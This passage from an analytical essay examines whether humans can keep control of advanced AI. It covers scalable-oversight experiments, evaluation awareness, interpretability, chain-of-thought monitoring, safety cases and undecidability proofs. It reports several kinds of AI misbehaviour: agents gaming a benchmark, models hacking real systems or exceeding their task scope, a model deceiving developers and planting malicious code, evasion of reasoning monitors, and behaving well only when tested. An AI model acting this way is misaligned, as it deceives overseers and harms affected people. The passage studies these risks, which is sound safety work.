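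Russell also rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence for AI. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program, so AI will not overtake people at a single moment. Control depends on how good a system is at a few things, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers and making long plans. One system could be superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins without threatening anyone's control, while another could become dangerous to its operators even though it is still worse than them at many other tasks.

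Whether a system would want to dominate is a separate question. Hinton told Zhao that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so people have to make sure that it doesn't want to. He may be too quick to give up on limiting what such a system can do, but his distinction between ability and desire is useful. Like the coffee robot, a system could also take control simply because that helps with its task. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, said of the agents that hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, "These models are not evil. They're amoral." He told Egan that they were just trying to complete their goals.

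The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to talk of what such systems want. In a reply to Hinton reported by Lichtenberg, he wrote that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, not beings themselves. He could well be right about consciousness, but the objection matters less for control, because a command that deletes a database has the same effect whether or not a being issued it.

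### How well weaker overseers judge stronger systems

Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor "scalable oversight". They cannot yet test it on a superintelligence, so they use weaker AI models, or people who don't know a subject, as stand-ins for future human overseers.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a teacher that often gets it wrong. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

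PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that reproduced its teacher's errors would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. That rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, which made it less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

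Burns and colleagues also explained why the real problem could be harder. A superhuman model may be very good at predicting human errors and could learn to reproduce them. Their strong models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which included good answers to the kinds of questions in the tests. A superhuman model will not have superhuman answers to learn from, because nobody will have written them. The experiment also did not include a student that was trying to mislead its teacher.

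The nine Claude agents worked on this problem with newer, small models. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, although another promising one failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

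The agents also gamed the test in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. In the programming task, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked instead of using the weak teacher. They kept finding new tricks as the researchers patched the test. This was a small case of people overseeing a system that was better than they were at the task. The researchers caught the cheating only after it had happened, and the 97% is probably somewhat inflated because the agents could keep checking their answers against the test.

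Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest. They had models play guards and escapers in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer.
- In Debate, a judge tries to choose the true answer after hearing two sides.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for sabotage in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company.

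The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points behind is expected to win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first trusted guard in general ability. Developers could use a chain of guards, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next guard, but oversight has to succeed at every step. With the best chain, the estimated success rate was about 52% for Debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. Debate's figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

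These are estimates from curves fitted to models of early 2025, and acting out an escape is much easier than escaping. The pattern across games is more informative than the percentages. In Debate, better models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than auditors, mainly because stronger models more often produced sabotage that worked, rather than because they hid it better. Whether oversight keeps up depends a lot on the task, and developers can partly choose which tasks their overseers do.

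Engels and colleagues also give a formula that shows why the "forever" in Russell's argument is so hard to achieve. If oversight has a probability *p* of failing permanently each time developers move to a stronger system, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, that chance falls to about one half after 69 rounds. A method that nearly always works is therefore not enough to keep control forever unless it improves or developers stop moving to stronger systems.

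Newer studies have focused on debate, which resembles the way voters rely on rival politicians. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the first model's defense of its own answer.

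The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong ones. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the answer less often once a critic had given its opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and these were tasks where a computer could check the answer.

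People may benefit more from debates than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life, and made sure that about half began with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements before and after a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

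Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first didn't help. Among AI judges given no particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a bad sign for plans to hand oversight to cheap models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a possible remedy, in which the two advisers resolve their disagreements step by step instead of competing. It reports that, for one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

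These results are evidence against the idea that an overseer must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, since weaker judges do better with the right help than alone. But the people in Carro and colleagues' debates were still wrong more than four times in ten, which falls far short of the confidence engineers can provide for lifts. These experiments also measured whether overseers could recognise a correct answer, and an overseer who recognises a danger still needs a way to stop the system.

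### Maternal instincts

Hinton's own proposal mostly doesn't rely on people outthinking AI. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said companies were wrong to try to keep AI systems submissive and should build in "maternal instincts" so that AI cares about people even when it is much smarter than they are. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*.

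Hinton's proposal aims for benevolence rather than control. His AI mother might overrule people for their own good, and they would have to trust her judgement, whereas the machine in Russell's assistance game defers to them. Hinton told Zhao that technology executives would dislike this because they would no longer be the boss.

Even if such a system could rewrite its own code to stop caring, he says, it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the baby. This is Bostrom's point about preserving goals, except that here the preserved goal benefits people. But if developers built in something slightly different from care, the system would have a reason to keep that too, and people might have no way to correct it.

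Nobody knows how to build the instinct. Egan reports that Hinton said it wasn't clear to him how to do it technically, but that researchers must work on it. He has suggested choosing training data more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he doesn't think this would be enough. He also told Zhao that, because no government wants AI to take over, countries could share methods for making it benevolent without revealing how to make it smarter. Sharing them would be valuable if the two kinds of knowledge are as separate as he thinks.

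He expects commercial competition to have the opposite effect. He compared it to the rivalry between bands of chimps, which he said made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that "nobody's putting much effort" into making AI systems that care about people.

Fei-Fei Li told CNN the day after Hinton's 2025 talk that this was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and said that nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity, according to Egan. Her objection is mainly about what people should aim for. Someone could accept it, still agree with Hinton that trying to keep control of a much smarter system won't work, and naturally conclude that people shouldn't build one. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, proposed collaborative relationships between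 people and AI instead of instilling human values, but it would still be unclear whether people could trust a far more capable partner.

The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that machines could have a maternal instinct. According to a TechCentral.ie column, he argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The column adds that simulated caring might not last when incentives change, and that maternal instinct is a culturally loaded idea that fits real mothers' experiences poorly. Hinton could reply that a machine needs only to behave caringly. But he would then have to explain what would make the caring last without the hormones that evolution gave mothers.

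One of Hinton's criticisms of alignment also applies to his proposal. He told Zhao that asking AI to align with human values is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people disagree so deeply. An AI mother would have eight billion children who disagree about what is good for them. Some of them are at war with one another, and caring about them all wouldn't be enough for her to decide whose side to take.

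## What reliable control requires, and whether tests or inspection can show it

The argument's fourth premise is that no existing test, inspection or proof shows that a given highly capable system is free of this danger. Unlike the other three premises, it is about what people know, so better evidence could make it false even if the systems themselves did not change. Assurance requires stating the limits on a system's behaviour, deciding how often the system may break them, and collecting evidence good enough to show that it breaks them no more often than that.

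### The failure rates other industries must meet

American and European regulators require any fault likely to destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. Russell used a meltdown risk of one in a million per year as his comparison for losing control of AI.

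An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year is allowed a risk of about one in 330,000 per year for each such fault. Russell's demand of one in a million is about three times as strict as that and a hundred times as strict as the nuclear benchmark. This is tough but not unreasonable, because the failure could be far worse than the loss of one aircraft or one reactor.

A calculated risk figure can be wrong. At least five power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why tiny risk estimates deserve suspicion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning behind an estimate contains a serious mistake, the estimate can't establish that the risk is as low as one in a million.

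Engineers show that an aircraft meets a failure rate of one in a billion hours by measuring its parts and combining the results, since a billion hours of flying is about 114,000 years. If two hydraulic systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Russell told the Senate that AI research used to resemble aeronautics in this respect, because people designed systems component by component and could usually predict what a change would do. That changed with deep learning, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

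Developers can still try this calculation on the safeguards around a model. Suppose a filter, a monitor and a sandbox each fail to stop a dangerous action one time in 100. If they fail independently, the action gets past all three one time in a million. But if an action that gets past one of them has an even chance of getting past each of the others, it gets past all three one time in 400. Failures are likely to happen together when the monitor is closely related to the model it watches, or when the model is looking for a way past the safeguards, a problem that hydraulic systems don't have.

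### Whether anything is proved safe before use

Sceptics reply that nobody proves any technology safe before using it. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after trials in thousands of people, and withdrew it in 2004 when a longer trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators knew that trials of that size would miss some dangers, but they accept this for medicines because doctors can report problems and companies can stop selling the drug.

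This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof, as Russell seemed to in 2023 when he asked for absolute certainty. It also applies to most AI products now on sale, which a company can withdraw in an afternoon. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception. Russell proposed that every copy of such a model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, but anyone with the weights could presumably remove that code.

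The reply is much weaker for a system that might resist correction, because releasing a product and fixing it later works only if people can still fix it. Much then depends on whether warning signs would come early enough. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers will probably see clumsy resistance before effective resistance. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

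### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system breaks a rule with probability *p* each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a single breach is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who see no breach can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

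Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when nobody in a trial suffered it.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number might be zero, but the testers can't know that from 10,000 runs.

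Software is much easier to test repeatedly than aircraft. Three million clean runs would support the claim that a system fails at most once in a million runs, and a large company could manage that many. But Russell's comparison is with a risk per year. If a system does 100 million tasks a year and a single failure could be disastrous, keeping the yearly risk below one in a million means a failure rate of about one in 100 trillion per task. Showing that would take 300 trillion clean runs. A million copies that each finished a test every second would need about nine and a half years.

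The requirement is less strict if a disaster takes several failures in a row, or if people can usually catch a failure before it does much harm. Either may be true of a particular system, but its developer would need evidence that it is.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*), so missing half doubles it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such miss. The company had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case among them in August while gathering material to share with METR.

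Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The size of the search is reassuring, although a Claude model was checking the work of other Claude models.

A failure rate also means little without knowing the conditions in which the failures occurred. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate predicts much about ordinary use, because all four incidents happened in one outside partner's tests, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

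Three divided by *n* bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. In Vaid's cheating experiments, for example, testing only lone agents would not have shown how many would cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour, so the developer can't simply add tests of the new version to the old count.

Finding a fault takes far fewer runs than ruling one out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of those runs, and they affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but a more precise estimate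 isn't needed to see that there is a problem.

### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may lead it to act differently. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results may show only how it behaves in tests. Tests of an aircraft wing don't have this problem, because the wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

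Researchers have measured in several ways how well models can tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them directly which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random example of each, it would pick out the test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

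Models also write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed patterns inside the network that were associated with being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which is fairly direct evidence that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

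If a model becomes more aware of being tested during training, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement in its behaviour is real. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that such thoughts made covert actions less likely. Probably only part of the improvement was real, therefore, and nobody could say exactly how much.

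The same dispute arose over Mythos 5 in October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether training had improved the newer models or the models had detected that they were being tested. More runs of the same test can't settle this, because the models would behave well in either case.

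Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the UK institute's September tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated software projects. The model created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, where its attacks would harm no one real. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

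Kirk has the stronger argument. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it never mistakes the real world for one. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, its models had been told they were in a simulation while they were connected to the open internet.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Toronto on November 11, 2026, that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He added that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. This was one of his reasons for wanting developers to slow down.

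The rule of three can give a much weaker bound when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of them. Of 10,000 clean runs, only 500 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 500, which allows 600,000 failures in 100 million uses instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs put no limit on the failure rate. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations, and keep monitoring a model after release. But a test realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it may have to give the model real access, in which case a failure does real damage.

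### Looking inside the network

Developers would not have to rely so heavily on sampling a model's behaviour if they understood how the model produces it. Interpretability research tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal computations. A single weight means nothing on its own, so researchers look for larger patterns that correspond to something a person can name.

One of the most impressive results came from Anthropic's March 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to answer short prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. They predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed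 it, which is much better evidence of what a pattern means than a plausible story.

The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. So a model's explanation of its own behaviour can accurately describe how people do a task but misdescribe how the model did it.

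Even so, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours each, explaining the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search would take about 9,000 working years. AI could do much of that work, but people would then need a reason to trust its explanations.

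Inspection has also found a fault that a model's developers hid on purpose. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective: exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams tried to find the objective without knowing what it was. Three succeeded, using a mixture of interpretability, searches through the training data and ordinary conversation with the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

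This strongly supports giving auditors more access. It more weakly supports the idea that an audit could show a model to be free of faults, since the teams knew they were looking for something. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the auditors know how often they miss faults. Researchers can estimate that rate by planting more faults, though planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

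In December 2025, Neel Nanda and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, towards whatever methods help with particular safety problems. That seems a sensible use of their time, but it also means developers cannot count on soon having a complete account of how a leading model works, which would be the nearest equivalent to an aircraft's blueprints.

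### Reading a model's reasoning

Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT, and it is much easier to read than a model's weights. A monitor, usually another AI model, can search it for signs of a harmful plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

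Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning being an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

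Models may find it harder to leave harmful plans out of their written reasoning than to leave out hints, because they are more likely to need to write down their steps when a task is complicated. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that researchers had told the models to evade them. But it found no sign that the models could hide reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

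That is probably the best news in this area, but it will not last long. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks, including more dangerous ones, with little or no written reasoning. Developers can also make the record unreliable by penalising a model for what it writes there, as the experiment by Baker and colleagues showed.

The same documentation reports that in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But the UK institute, as Jackson reports, found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. These findings can both be true, since OpenAI's is an overall result and the institute's comes from simulated cyber work. But a buyer who read only one of them would reach a different conclusion about whether the model was getting safer, depending on which one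 it was.

### Safety cases

Since no single method is enough, developers have begun to combine several in safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants have written them for decades. The operator, rather than the regulator, must identify what could go wrong and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

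OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Regulators usually check a product before it is sold, but an AI agent can do damage while it is still in training, as that summer's incidents showed. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

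OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published later, on November 18, reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI sets these requirements itself and can change them.

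Anthropic's August report is the closest thing to a worked example. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Claude contributed a review of the assessment.

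The case that such misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker findings. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment each suggest it is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the models' actual training each suggest it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could mislead Anthropic in more than one of the four. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

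### What outside evaluators concluded

Anthropic now rates the risk from its own models slightly higher than it did in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

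METR gave its verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was to agree that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

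The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they did not change any conclusion. Still, an evaluator with no product to sell found a developer's best case insufficient, even though it thought the conclusion was probably right. The fourth premise is only about whether a system has been shown to be safe, not whether people believe it is.

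Relying on a model's limited abilities is reasonable, but the argument stops holding as models improve. It also requires knowing those limits. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still thought, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

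METR reached similarly mixed conclusions about a different danger, that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

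By November METR was less relaxed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen much more private material this time, but most of it is still private. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This secrecy is understandable, but it means everyone else has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

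Anthropic gets so much of this scrutiny partly because it publishes so much about its models, so it would be unfair to conclude that they are riskier than those of a company that has released no comparable argument. Access is slowly widening. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

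The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the whole field by Bengio and colleagues, concluded in February that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed. The report also concluded that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a serious loss of control, and METR later accepted Anthropic's rating for the same reason. Models have improved a good deal since February, so that judgement is now more out of date than the others.

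### The model OpenAI scrapped

Tests do catch problems, and in September 2026 they stopped a major release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for further directions.

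Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That makes the two faults look worse together, because operators have a chance to correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and admits it, but may not if the agent also deceives them.

OpenAI scrapped the release even though its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. It had already paused some training that summer over similar concerns. This case counts against the view that companies will always ignore a bad test result. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company, with strong financial reasons to release its best model, should not be the one that decides.

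The episode shows that the tests can detect this kind of fault when a model has a lot of it and doesn't hide it well, but not how many faults the tests miss. Counting those would require knowing about faulty models that passed, and the only public sign of one would be an incident after release.

How a developer responds to a failed test also matters. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive and a test catches 18 of them. If the developer discards those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 are deceptive, or about 2%. If it retrains them until they pass, and half stop being deceptive and half only learn to pass, then 11 of the 100 are deceptive, all of which passed the test. Retraining is still reasonable, because discarding a base model wastes an enormous amount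 of work. But OpenAI will learn more about whether it has fixed the faults from tests it kept out of the retraining than from those the model already failed.

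## Whether control can be proved, or proved impossible

Tests check only a sample of a system's behaviour, whereas a proof could cover all of it, including situations nobody thought to test. If someone proved that a highly capable system would always remain correctable, the fourth premise would be false for that system. Some researchers argue that such proofs are mathematically impossible, which would strengthen the claim that nobody has assured control into the claim that nobody can. Others, including Russell, want developers to build systems that come with proofs.

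### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches −1 never does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem, and they call a question "undecidable" if no program can always answer it correctly.

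Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, which reads any program's code and correctly reports "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could write a new program that runs the checker on the new program's own code. If the checker reports "stops", the new program goes into an endless loop, and if it reports "runs forever", the new program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

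People can still work out whether many particular programs stop, including the two counting programs. Turing showed only that no single method works for every program.

In the 1950s Henry Rice extended this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X, for example, or ever produces a harmful output. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the code is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting them.

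### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied Turing's result to AI, and they published a journal version in 2021. They start by supposing that a procedure called Harm can always decide whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. Then they take any program *T* with any input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm, which does two things:

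1. It runs *T* on *I*, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If that finishes, it harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* stops. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore show whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct, and it would work equally well for a program that rings a bell instead of harming people. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people. A web browser can also run any program on a web page, but it gives those programs no instruction for erasing the user's disk, so its designers don't need to predict which programs would use one.

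Their definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A safeguard that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would fail this test, even though most operators would be very glad to have it.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that confirming a program is safe is harder than detecting an unsafe one. In the paper, a gatekeeper should admit only programs that will never "open the safe". Running an unsafe program for long enough will always expose it, because it eventually opens the safe. But no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because a program that hasn't opened the safe yet might do so at the next step.

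One of his example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe to admit only if there is no such number, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote the paper in November. The gatekeeper can therefore understand this short program perfectly and still not know whether to admit it.

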